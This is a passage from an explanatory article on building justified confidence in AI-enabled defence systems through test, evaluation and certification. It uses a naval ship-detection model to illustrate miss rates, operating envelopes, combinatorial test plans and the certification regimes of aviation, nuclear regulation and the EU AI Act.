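# Justified confidence in AI-enabled systems: building it through test and evaluation over time

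## What justified confidence means

Justified confidence in a system is confidence that is based on evidence of how the system behaves and limited to what that evidence supports. The term comes from software and systems engineering. It is now common in defence work on artificial intelligence (AI), because armed forces want to use machine-learning software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from its design. In that work, the term applies to AI-enabled systems, which are whole systems, including hardware, software and operators, in which AI performs at least one function. People who build, buy and use these systems gain justified confidence mainly through test and evaluation before and after release.

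A navy that flies drones over coastal waters might receive more images than its analysts can study closely, so it adds a detector, an image-recognition model trained on labelled photographs. The detector flags the images in which it finds a ship, and a human analyst looks at those first. Every image that contains a ship is a demand, an occasion on which the detector must act correctly. If it doesn't flag such an image, it has missed a ship, which is a failure. It can also flag an image of empty sea. These false alarms take up the analyst's time, but they are a separate problem with a separate rate.

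Suppose the engineers report a miss rate of 3%, meaning the detector failed to flag three of every 100 images with a ship in them. The navy can't decide from that figure alone whether to rely on the detector. It also needs to know which images the engineers used and how many, whether the figure would hold in fog or next winter, and whether 3% is good enough for the job.

### From an engineering standard to military AI

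The phrase comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, a vocabulary standard from two international standards organisations and IEEE, an association of engineers. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. The definition is older than this edition, which replaced the 2019 one in December 2025, and is not specific to AI. It covers any system people depend on, especially systems that are complex, novel or built on technology with a history of problems (the standard's example is software).

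The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. The claim sets limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about that value, and it holds for a stated time under stated conditions. For example, a claim could be that a detector will miss at most 5% of ships over the next twelve months in daylight images of open water taken by a given camera from between 500 and 1,500 metres, with a stated limit on the uncertainty. Evidence for that claim does not extend to night images, a different camera or the year after. "The detector works" does not meet the definition because it gives no limits, time or conditions.

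The standard also requires stronger grounds for confidence when people rely more on the system. Fairly weak grounds may be enough if the analyst still looks at every image and the detector only sets the order. The navy needs much stronger grounds if nobody looks at the unflagged images, because then nobody will catch a ship that the detector misses.

The term reached defence policy in 2021 through *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter in the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI. The commissioners took the phrase from the 2019 edition of the standard. They argued that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, or behave unpredictably with serious consequences, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. They thought existing testing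 methods were insufficient to prevent this. They also asked "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?", because they held that acceptable performance often involves a decision to accept some risk.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, make justified confidence one of five criteria for judging whether a military AI system is ready for use. A system might have a 5% error rate in ideal conditions, and perhaps a higher one at the margins. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations, so no single number can define justified confidence. They argue that complete confidence is impossible in either case because some ways of failing will remain unknown. They call for documented testing and a clear understanding of the system's limits.

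*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee's study for the US Air Force, develops the idea further by contrasting justified confidence with aircrews' trust in new aircraft. That trust is close to a yes-or-no matter and is based on seventy years of flight testing. Once the test community approves an aircraft, crews start out trusting it and learn its warnings and limits in training. AI has no comparable record, so the committee expected users to gain confidence gradually. Calibrating that confidence, which means keeping it in line with how the system really performs, will be "continuous and cumulative" and "will never end".

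Evaluation cannot end because sea traffic, weather and cameras change, and so does the model. When performance drops, developers retrain it on new data, and, as the National Academies committee noted, every retraining produces a newer version that someone must evaluate again.

Success in low-risk tasks is a poor basis for confidence in high-risk ones. For example, a year of correctly flagging tankers at noon is weak evidence that a system will correctly flag wooden boats at dusk. The committee should have been more cautious when it wrote that continued success in low-risk tasks will generally give users more confidence when they face high-risk ones. This is a plausible prediction of how users will behave, but it doesn't mean their confidence is justified.

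### Trust, trustworthiness, confidence and assurance

Writers on AI often use trust, trustworthiness, confidence and assurance interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing trust between people, treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The same distinction applies to machines. An analyst may trust the detector, but whether the detector is trustworthy doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it. Confidence is a degree of belief in a particular claim, and assurance, in the standard's sense, is what justifies that degree of belief.

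Trust, trustworthiness and assurance do not always occur together. An analyst may trust a bad detector because a colleague speaks well of it, while a good one goes unused because nobody has tested it. David Tate, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, compares the present state of machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, also gives an example of trust without assurance. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to a regulator.

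Tate defines a trustworthy system by three conditions, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

- Used correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
- Used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

The last condition is unusual because it makes human behaviour part of the test of a machine. Tate argues for it partly with the example of software that reads medical images. Such software helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patients fared worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Even if it missed few ships, the ship detector could fail in the same way if it raised so many false alarms that the analysts learned to ignore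 it.

Tate defines a system as assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Assurance, unlike trustworthiness, is therefore relative to whose confidence counts, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the available evidence supports. The same detector could be assured for counting cargo traffic but not for enforcing a blockade. It could also become assured without any change to its code if someone gathered the missing evidence.

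Tate therefore argues that developers can work towards trustworthiness on their own, but that gaining the appropriate trust of regulators, operators and the public takes further deliberate work, because each group needs different evidence and explanations. He is criticising the executives and engineers who often say that developers must "build in" trust. Some of them plainly mean trustworthiness when they write "trust", so the dispute is partly about words. The wording still does damage if it leads a programme to treat good design as a substitute for evidence that others can examine.

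The National Academies' account conflates two different things. It describes justified confidence as certainty achieved through direct evidence from tests, but also as a matter of how well a system can justify its decisions. A detector could have thousands of well-documented trials behind it and offer no reasons for its flags, or explain every flag fluently without any such trials.

### Testing and evaluation

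*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. An authority outside the test organisation typically decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. When engineers run the detector on 2,000 images that contain ships and count 60 misses, they are testing. When they compare the 3% miss rate with a requirement of at most 5%, they are evaluating. An admiral can still decide not to put the detector into service. The admiral may want a certificate, which is a formal decision that the system meets defined requirements, or an assurance case, which is a written argument from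 the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptable.

Armed forces divide testing into two kinds. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. Contractors and the government both carry it out to get feedback on the design before production or deployment begins, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Developmental testing of the ship detector would mostly involve running it on labelled images in a laboratory.

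Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the job with the system in realistic conditions. Here, testers would have ordinary analysts work at their usual consoles, with live images arriving at the usual rate, and count the ships that the analysts and detector together fail to find. A detector that meets its specification in the laboratory can still fail this test, for example because its flags appear too late to be useful.

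The US Air Force traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases. A design that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, one that passed moved on to operational testing, and a formal milestone marked the end of testing and development. That sequence suits a product that reaches a final form, but a regularly retrained model never does. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, therefore urges the department to treat test and evaluation as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life rather than as a single event. Binding policy has changed more slowly. GAO found that the rules for the two acquisition routes that take most US weapons spending largely lacked practices such as iterative testing and early involvement of testers. In November 2025, too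 late for GAO to assess the effect, the Secretary of Defense ordered changes that included a more adaptable approach to testing but also less oversight of it.

### Why nobody can test every case

Testers cannot reach certainty by trying the detector on every image it could receive, because there are too many. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of those would be meaningless noise, but even those that resemble the sea are far too many to test.

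The number of possible conditions is only part of the difficulty, since nobody tests an aircraft at every combination of speed, altitude and weather either. Test pilots take measurements at chosen points, and engineers infer what happens in between. This works because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why this inference fails for machine learning. With many common techniques, a small change in the input can produce a sudden large change in the output, and in most cases no theory predicts where. Unacceptable results may therefore be scattered among good ones instead of concentrated at the edge of a known range. The detector might find a trawler in one frame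 and miss it in the next because the glare on the water has shifted slightly. Testers may be unable to reproduce the failure because they cannot recreate the input exactly.

Inspecting the model is little help. A vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An engineer cannot read them like rules in ordinary code, because they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of ships and water. However, formal methods, which are techniques of mathematical proof, can sometimes bound a trained model's worst errors.

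Measurements that developers make during training indicate how a system will perform in operation only if the training data represent the conditions of use. The National Academies committee distinguishes sound data, in which each example is legitimate, from complete data, in which the examples cover everything the system may meet. A collection of summer photographs of cargo ships may have perfect labels but contain no ice, no fog and hardly any small boats. Completeness is harder to achieve than soundness because rare events are hard to collect, developers cannot record events that have not happened yet, and gaps in the data are difficult to find.

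An average can therefore be misleading. Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 test images showed large ships, of which the detector missed 10, and the other 100 showed small wooden boats, of which it missed 50. The overall miss rate is still 3%, but the detector misses half of the wooden boats. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends that testers characterise average and worst-case performance separately, possibly using different methods.

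If testers sample images in the same proportions as they occur in real use, they can estimate how often the detector will fail, although they cannot predict which image it will fail on next. They know less about the detector than an engineer knows about a bridge, but they know enough to support a claim.

### Different people need different claims

The National Academies committee concluded that how much testing is enough depends on the end user as much as on the developers and the test organisation. It also said that justified confidence means different things at different levels. In terms of the standard's definition, testers, analysts and senior officials each need confidence in a different claim.

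The testers want to know whether this version of the detector meets its specification, which is to miss at most 5% of ships in images of the agreed kind. The 60 misses in 2,000 images are direct evidence about this.

The analyst does not know which images contain ships, so a rate per ship image is of limited use to her. She needs to know how often an unflagged image contains one. Suppose that the detector misses 3% of ship images and wrongly flags 3% of empty ones. In quiet waters, where 1,000 of every 10,000 images contain a ship, it leaves 8,760 images unflagged, and 30 of them contain a ship, or about one in 290. In a busy strait, where 5,000 of every 10,000 contain a ship, it leaves 5,000 unflagged, and 150 of them contain one, or about one in 33. The miss rate is the same in both places, but an analyst who moves from quiet waters to the strait and keeps skipping unflagged images will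 miss ships almost nine times as often per image skipped. She also needs to know in which conditions the detector tends to go wrong, so that she can rely on it where it is right and overrule it elsewhere.

Senior officials have to decide whether the navy should use the detector for a given mission. They need to justify the claim that analysts will do better with the detector than without it, and that the navy can tolerate the failures that remain. To judge this claim, they need to know how the system should behave, where its limits lie, how it may fail and what would follow. If the mission is to count cargo traffic, the missed wooden boats hardly matter. If it is to catch smugglers who travel in wooden boats, officials need the 50% figure for those boats, because the overall 3%, though correct, does not support their claim.

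## What certification shows and what it leaves open

An admiral who wants the ship detector certified is asking an authorised body outside the project to decide whether the detector meets its requirements and to take responsibility for that decision.

The certifier first fixes the configuration by recording exactly which system is under examination. For the detector, that would be one version of the trained model, the software around it, the computer that runs it, the camera and the analysts' instructions. The certifier then fixes the requirements, usually by taking them from a standard or regulation and adding limits for the intended use. Next, the certifier checks compliance by reviewing the developers' records, inspecting the system, and running or witnessing tests. Finally, the certifier grants the certificate, grants it with conditions or refuses it. A certificate covers only the recorded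 configuration, so if the engineers retrain the detector in March, someone has to decide whether January's certificate still applies.

The compliance check can draw on evidence about the product and evidence about the process. Product evidence shows how the finished system behaves, for example that it had 60 misses in 2,000 images. Process evidence shows how people built the system, for example that two people independently labelled every training image. Careful labelling makes a low miss rate more likely, but a record of it doesn't show what the miss rate is.

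### Aircraft software

Certification of aircraft software relies mainly on evidence about the development process. US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operating life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of at most 10<sup>−9</sup>, or one in a billion, per flight hour. Nobody can test software for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before its first commercial flight. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that Western regulators therefore ask developers to show that they followed good practice, rather than to prove statistically that design faults, including software faults, will cause few enough failures. For software, regulators accept compliance with DO-178C, guidelines from the US standards body RTCA that its European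 counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C.

DO-178C sorts software into levels according to how serious a failure would be. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) lists 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Much of the work is examining requirements, specifications and code, and tracing each to the others. Developers also run tests, chosen to exercise each requirement and the structure of the code. Because these tests are not a random sample of what happens in flight, they don't yield a failure rate, and a developer can meet all 71 objectives without estimating the probability that the software will fail.

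### How good practice could support a claim about failures

It isn't obvious what a developer gains by meeting 71 objectives instead of 26, because the assessors don't expect to find faults at this stage and would doubt the whole development process if they did. Rushby and colleagues propose that the extra work increases confidence that the software contains no faults of the kind that could cause the failure in question.

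Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free in this sense, and q the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, such as one flight, if it is not. Fault-free software never fails, so the probability of failure on one flight is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × q = (1 − p)q.

Now consider n flights. Fault-free software survives them all with certainty. Faulty software survives one flight with probability 1 − q and, if the flights are independent, survives n of them with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the chance of no failure in n flights:

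p + (1 − p)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

The software is either faulty on every flight or fault-free on every flight, so the chance of surviving n flights is not the one-flight figure, 1 − (1 − p)q, raised to the power n. That calculation assumes the software could be faulty on one flight and fault-free on the next. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.001, it gives a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 flights, when the correct figure is 90%.

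The table shows the chance of no failure when q is 0.001, first for software that is 90% likely to be fault-free and then for software that certainly has a fault.

| Flights | p = 0.9 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.7% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | practically 0 |

The chance of no failure never falls below p, however many flights there are. If assessors could justify a p of 0.99 from the development process, they could be at least 99% confident that the software would not fail during the life of the fleet. This would explain how evidence about the process can support a claim about failures that nobody could test directly.

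Certifiers and passengers also want some protection in case the software does have a fault, and for that they need the second term of the formula to stay well above zero. Evidence that q is small has to come from operation without failures. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, whereas flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. Those tests are far too few to support a prediction for the whole lifetime. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers don't need one. At first they need enough confidence for perhaps six months of flying by the few aircraft delivered in that time. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. (The calculations for widening use in this way come later.)

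If this account is right, an aircraft certificate permits a limited amount of flying, and confidence in the aircraft then grows with experience in service, much as the National Academies committee expected for AI. Certification and accumulated evidence would then differ less than people usually assume. Aviation practice gives the account some support, because authorities have for decades required operators to report serious incidents and used the reports to improve safety.

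The account is still a reconstruction of what certifiers do, and it depends on a number that nobody has measured. Rushby and colleagues suggested estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives address. They also suggested counting the systems in service that have never failed in this way. They admitted that both methods have weaknesses.

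### The British nuclear regulator's two legs

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for evidence about both the process and the product. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), divides the case for a computer-based safety system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, into two "legs". For the first, production excellence, the developers must show that they followed suitable standards, managed quality and tested every function. For the second, independent confidence-building, a team separate from the suppliers examines the finished system, preferably with different methods. Strength in one leg can reduce what inspectors expect of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must not only correct them but also review the production process to establish that similar errors did not occur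 elsewhere.

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, which can form part of either leg. Testers draw demands at random in proportion to how often they occur in real use, make sure that one test cannot affect another, and run them on the configuration that will go into service. They need about 46,000 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and about 7,000 to show it with 50% confidence, which may be enough for some risk models. Inspectors still expect the case for the software to rest mainly on engineering analysis, with statistics in support.

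One failure in 10,000 demands is also the best figure ONR thinks anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. The Sizewell B reactor needed protection that would fail on at most one demand in ten million. Its designers met this target by combining a primary system with a secondary one, which they claimed was simple and built from hardware alone. Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic than the aviation one, but they point out that each nuclear system is one of several layers of defence, so none of them alone has to reach anything like 10<sup>−9</sup>.

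### Where machine learning does not fit

The aviation method begins with requirements that engineers can refine step by step until they know what each part of the program has to do. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a ship looks like, so the engineers trained the detector on examples. They can still set requirements for its performance, but these are easy to get wrong. The Department of Defense guidebook warns against comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans", because it isn't clear whether that means the average human or the best one, or typical or peak performance.

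Tracing requirements to code also fails for the detector. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the lines that carry out a requirement and question any lines left over, but no reviewer can find the detector's parameters responsible for detecting wooden boats. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, add that slight changes in the settings or starting values of training can produce very different models. Two teams could therefore follow the same careful process and end up with detectors that fail on different images, so evidence about the process is less informative than it is for hand-written code.

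The third difficulty is that certification is based on a fixed product, while developers keep retraining models. The Department of Defense expects this to particularly burden the people who approve models for use, because they must judge which revised versions need a new examination.

In the formula of Rushby and colleagues, p is zero for any claim that the detector never misses a ship, because the engineers already know that it sometimes does. With a miss rate of 3%, its chance of finding every ship in 100 ship images is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%, and this chance shrinks as the number of images grows. With p at zero, all the confidence has to come from evidence about q, which means testing the product.

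Engineers can try to recover the first term by surrounding the model with conventional software. In one design the guidebook describes, an overseer switches from the machine-learning component to a simpler one, known to be safe, whenever necessary. Certifiers could then assess the overseer and the simpler component with established methods. This suits systems that have an obvious safe action, such as stopping a crane. It is harder for self-driving cars because, as Bishop and colleagues note, road hazards may be hard to detect and resolve. It is also impossible to estimate how well a safety monitor will work without considering the particular vehicle it monitors.

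### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest attempt to apply product approval to AI. AI systems that it classes as high-risk must undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market, to check that they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment alone, which is not certification in the sense used here. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, are involved mainly with biometric systems and with products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside approval.

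The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessment. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Aviation keeps its own approval system, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* require the officials who write its detailed rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

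Under the Act, a high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore describe a programme of retraining, with limits on how much performance may change, and have it assessed once. A later section takes up the separate question of how far evidence about the old version applies to the new one.

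None of this binds the navy, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion would not cover the supplier's sale of the same detector to a civilian port authority, and the high-risk requirements would apply if the port's use fell into a high-risk class.

Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the Act for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They compared a trained model to a knife that its developers had tried on some apples, broccoli and ripe melons, and that then failed on other apples and on unripe melons. A buyer who is told only that the knife is for cutting vegetables can't know how often it will fail. The final Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to standards, so much of the criticism still applies. But a law that covers both hiring software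 and medical scanners could hardly set one error rate, so the limits have to come from the standards for each field or from an analysis of the risks of each use.

### Certifying a statistical claim

Nessler and colleagues propose that certifiers make a statistical test central to their work. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has built a scheme on this idea. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme, which has three main elements: a definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements and a test on independent samples from that domain.

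The definition must cover the intended use, the technical conditions for inputs and the procedure for drawing samples. For the ship detector, it would specify the waters, seasons, camera and range of heights, and how to pick images from the navy's flights. Another team should be able to repeat the procedure.

The sampling procedure can change the result. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that detects scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. Suppose it classifies 85% of the blue parts correctly but only 5% of the red ones. On a random sample from production, its accuracy is 69%. On a sample with equal numbers of each colour, it is 45%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who doesn't know how the testers chose the parts cannot interpret either.

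The certifier then asks whether a good result could easily be luck. Suppose the requirement is an accuracy above 90%, and the system gets 94 out of 100 samples right. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. If the certifier accepts at most a 5% risk of passing such a system, this result is too weak. With 188 right out of 200, which is also 94%, that probability falls to about 3%, and the system passes.

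The test samples have to be new to the developers. Researchers often compare models on a fixed public test set, but Nessler and colleagues reject this approach for certification because, once a certificate has commercial value, nobody can rule out that information about the test set has found its way into training. The TÜV AUSTRIA auditors have met simpler versions of the problem, such as developers who put some frames of a video in the training data and others in the test data. In other cases, developers had used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions instead of collecting real pictures, so a detector that passed a test on artificially fogged photographs might still fail in real fog.

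This scheme gives the navy much better evidence than a file of documents would, but only about the domain that the testers sampled. It is also fairly new, and Schweighofer and colleagues state that it is neither an accredited scheme nor the assessment that the AI Act requires, although they expect it to meet the coming standards. They work for or with the company that sells it, and one of the three critics of the draft Act was a TÜV AUSTRIA manager. These ties are a reason to want outside evidence on how certified systems perform in service, though they don't invalidate the statistics, which anyone can check.

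### What an independent authority adds

Developers who run their own statistical tests choose the domain, the samples and the pass mark for a product they want to sell. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for evaluation by a third party that has no conflict of interest with the AI industry. It also calls for tests of deployed systems as well as models, and for standardised results so that buyers and governments can rank systems by trustworthiness. For example, if one supplier reports 97% for its detector on summer images and another reports 92% on a full year's, a navy can't tell which detector is better until somebody tests both on the same sample.

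Some assessors are more independent than others. For the most critical nuclear systems, ONR wants one group to carry out the independent checks and another to judge whether those checks were adequate. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, when the AI Office has a notified body assess a system, the provider pays that body directly. This is common in certification, but it gives the assessor a reason to keep the provider happy.

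Certifiers with legal authority can also refuse to approve a system, and the supplier must then fix the problem, accept a narrower use or stay off the market. If a test team without that authority reports that a detector misses half of all wooden boats, a programme manager under pressure to deliver may field it anyway. Authorities can also act after approval. The European Union has given its AI Office the power to inspect premises, demand access to the systems it supervises, impose fines and have those systems withdrawn. These powers give developers a reason to produce good evidence and make it clear who has to answer for a bad decision.

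### What certifiers need from testers

An American ship detector would need several approvals, because different military authorities certify safety, cybersecurity, the ability to work with other forces' systems and, for aircraft, airworthiness. Autonomous weapons also need a further review under a Pentagon directive. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the features of machine learning most likely to affect these decisions and explains how developmental testers can help certifiers with each.

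| Feature | What testers need to find out | Approvals that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Whether the data cover the conditions of use, and whether they contain bias, private information or deliberate corruption | Safety, airworthiness, cybersecurity, weapons review |
| Work between people and machine | Workload, fatigue, training needs and the time that operators have to react | Safety, airworthiness, weapons review |
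| Brittleness | How much small changes in input alter the output, and for which inputs | Safety, airworthiness, weapons review |
| Robustness | How bad the worst performance is, how likely it is, and what limits the harm | All of the above, and work with other systems |
| Exposure to attack | Whether an enemy could mislead the model by tampering with data, inputs or surroundings | Safety, airworthiness, cybersecurity, weapons review |
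| Development process | How developers collected, altered and divided the data, and whether the training goal matches the mission | Cybersecurity, checks on responsible use of AI |

Certifiers can answer many of the questions about data and the development process from developers' records. The questions in the other rows require experiments on the detector and its operators. A certifier may read that the training set contains 4,000 photographs of small boats, but testers still have to vary the light, the distance and the sea state to learn when the detector stops finding such boats.

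## How developers and testers find a system's limits

To learn when the ship detector stops finding small boats, testers write down the conditions in which the navy plans to use it. They split these conditions into parts, choose which combinations to try and measure the results. They then test more where the detector fails and record the limits they find. Developers do much of the same work while they design the model, usually knowing more about how it works internally.

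### Stating the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which people intend to use a system and for which they make claims about it. For an aircraft, it might consist of the permitted altitudes, speeds and weather. Suppose the navy wants to use the detector with one type of camera, from heights of 500 to 1,500 metres, over coastal waters, by day and night, in anything from clear air to fog, and in waves of up to two metres. Ice and snow lie outside this envelope, so the testers make no claims about the detector in those conditions.

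The envelope describes what the navy wants, and the detector may not work in all of it. Testers therefore pick out factors that could affect performance and divide each into levels:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Visibility | clear, haze, fog |
| Sea | calm, moderate, rough |
| Vessel | large ship, metal boat, wooden boat |

Four factors at three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, or cells. One cell, for example, holds the images of wooden boats at night, in fog, on a rough sea. Within a cell, testers let the height, the camera angle and all other conditions vary as they would in use.

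If nobody lists a factor, testers will cover it only by accident. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems discusses a self-driving car that hit an articulated bus in San Francisco, where such buses are common. One failing behind the accident was that testing had not covered all the safety-critical features of the car's surroundings. The levels of each factor are also coarse. "Night", for example, includes both a full moon and thick cloud, and the detector may work in only one of those conditions.

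### Choosing which combinations to test

The most thorough plan is to test every cell. If the detector finds the ship in all of 59 images drawn independently from one cell, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of ships there, because a detector that missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 59. Doing this in all 81 cells takes 4,779 images.

A detector that misses 3% of ships in a cell meets the requirement, but it has only about a one-in-six chance of getting through 59 images without a miss. Testers would therefore usually need a larger sample that allows for some misses. For the rarest cells, the navy might have to fly for years to collect even 59 suitable images.

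Combinatorial testing saves effort by covering every combination of a few factors at a time. For the detector, nine runs cover every pair of levels:

| Run | Light | Visibility | Sea | Vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | calm | large ship |
| 2 | day | haze | moderate | metal boat |
| 3 | day | fog | rough | wooden boat |
| 4 | dusk | clear | moderate | wooden boat |
| 5 | dusk | haze | rough | large ship |
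| 6 | dusk | fog | calm | metal boat |
| 7 | night | clear | rough | metal boat |
| 8 | night | haze | calm | wooden boat |
| 9 | night | fog | moderate | large ship |

Each of the 54 pairs of levels, such as fog with a wooden boat, appears in exactly one run. With 59 images per run, the plan takes 531 images.

The nine-run plan works if a failure depends on only one or two factors. Suppose the detector misses 60% of wooden boats at night in fog, but only 1% of ships in all other conditions. The plan includes night with fog, night with a wooden boat, and fog with a wooden boat, but never all three at once. Testers would measure a miss rate of about 1% in every run and have no reason to suspect a problem. They would need 27 runs to cover every combination of levels for any three factors, and all 81 to be sure of covering a failure that depends on four. Coverage also measures only which combinations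 they have tried. One image per run would complete the plan but provide almost no evidence about the miss rate.

The nine runs leave 72 cells untested. Test planners often fill such gaps with design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for choosing test points and interpolating between them. Like flight testing, these methods depend on performance changing smoothly between test points, and they use the scatter at those points to judge how large the errors between them could be. The Department of Defense therefore warns that the methods tend to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are. The methods may still be adequate for estimating average performance, but to find the worst performance, testers need to look deliberately for failures between the planned points.

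### Measuring each condition separately

Suppose the testers run the detector on 10,000 images, a tenth of which show a ship, and get these results:

| | Images | With a ship | Ships missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 900 | 10 | 243 | 97.2% | 1.1% |
| Night | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 27 | 95.3% | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 270 | 97.0% | 3.0% |

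Accuracy is the share of images that the detector classifies correctly. The detector misses one ship in five at night, but its accuracy of 97% looks good. The problem can't be seen in the overall miss rate of 3% either, and neither could the missed wooden boats earlier. But with accuracy, it can't be seen even in the night row, because 900 of those 1,000 images show empty sea, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate at night.

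A badly chosen measure can do harm before testing begins, because developers train the model to score well on it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack alarm whose contractor earns more for a higher detection rate. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the alarm may go off falsely too often for troops to use it. Composite scores don't solve this. In ship detection, for example, the widely used F1 score gives equal weight to finding the ships and to being right when flagging one, but few commanders would weigh the two equally. Testers therefore need to ask which measure the developers optimised and compare it with what the mission requires.

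### Searching near the failures

Once testers know that the detector does badly at night, they can look for the point at which it starts to fail with an adaptive search, in which each result determines the next test. Suppose that in simulated night images the detector finds nearly all wooden boats that appear 40 pixels long and misses most that appear 8 pixels long. The testers run a batch at 24 pixels, then try 16 if the result is good or 32 if it is bad. By halving the interval each time, they locate the change to within one pixel in five batches, instead of the 31 needed to test every length in between.

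Halving the interval assumes that the detector only gets better as boats get larger. If it also fails at 30 pixels, perhaps because boats of that size resemble wave crests, the search may never test that size. Testers can reduce this risk by starting from many random points, or by using software that varies several factors at once and moves towards images where the detector's confidence is lowest. This software needs a simulator that the responsible authority has approved for the purpose. Even then, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. The results also don't give the miss rate in use, because the software seeks out images that the detector is likely to miss. Finding 200 misses in 1,000 such images doesn't mean that the rate in use is 20%.

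Labelling thousands of new images is slow, but testers can sometimes do without labels. In metamorphic testing, they change an image in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Mirroring an image should not change whether the detector flags a ship, and painting sea over the ship should remove the flag. Any other result exposes an error. However, a detector that misses a ship in both the original and the mirrored image passes the test.

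Testers can also check whether the detector relies on the vessel itself or on something around it. They might cover one part of an image after another and record how the detector's score changes. If the score falls sharply when they cover the wake but barely changes when they cover the hull, the detector is probably recognising wakes and may miss boats at anchor. The testers would then have a fifth factor to add to their plan, whether the vessel is moving.

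### Simulation at several levels of fidelity

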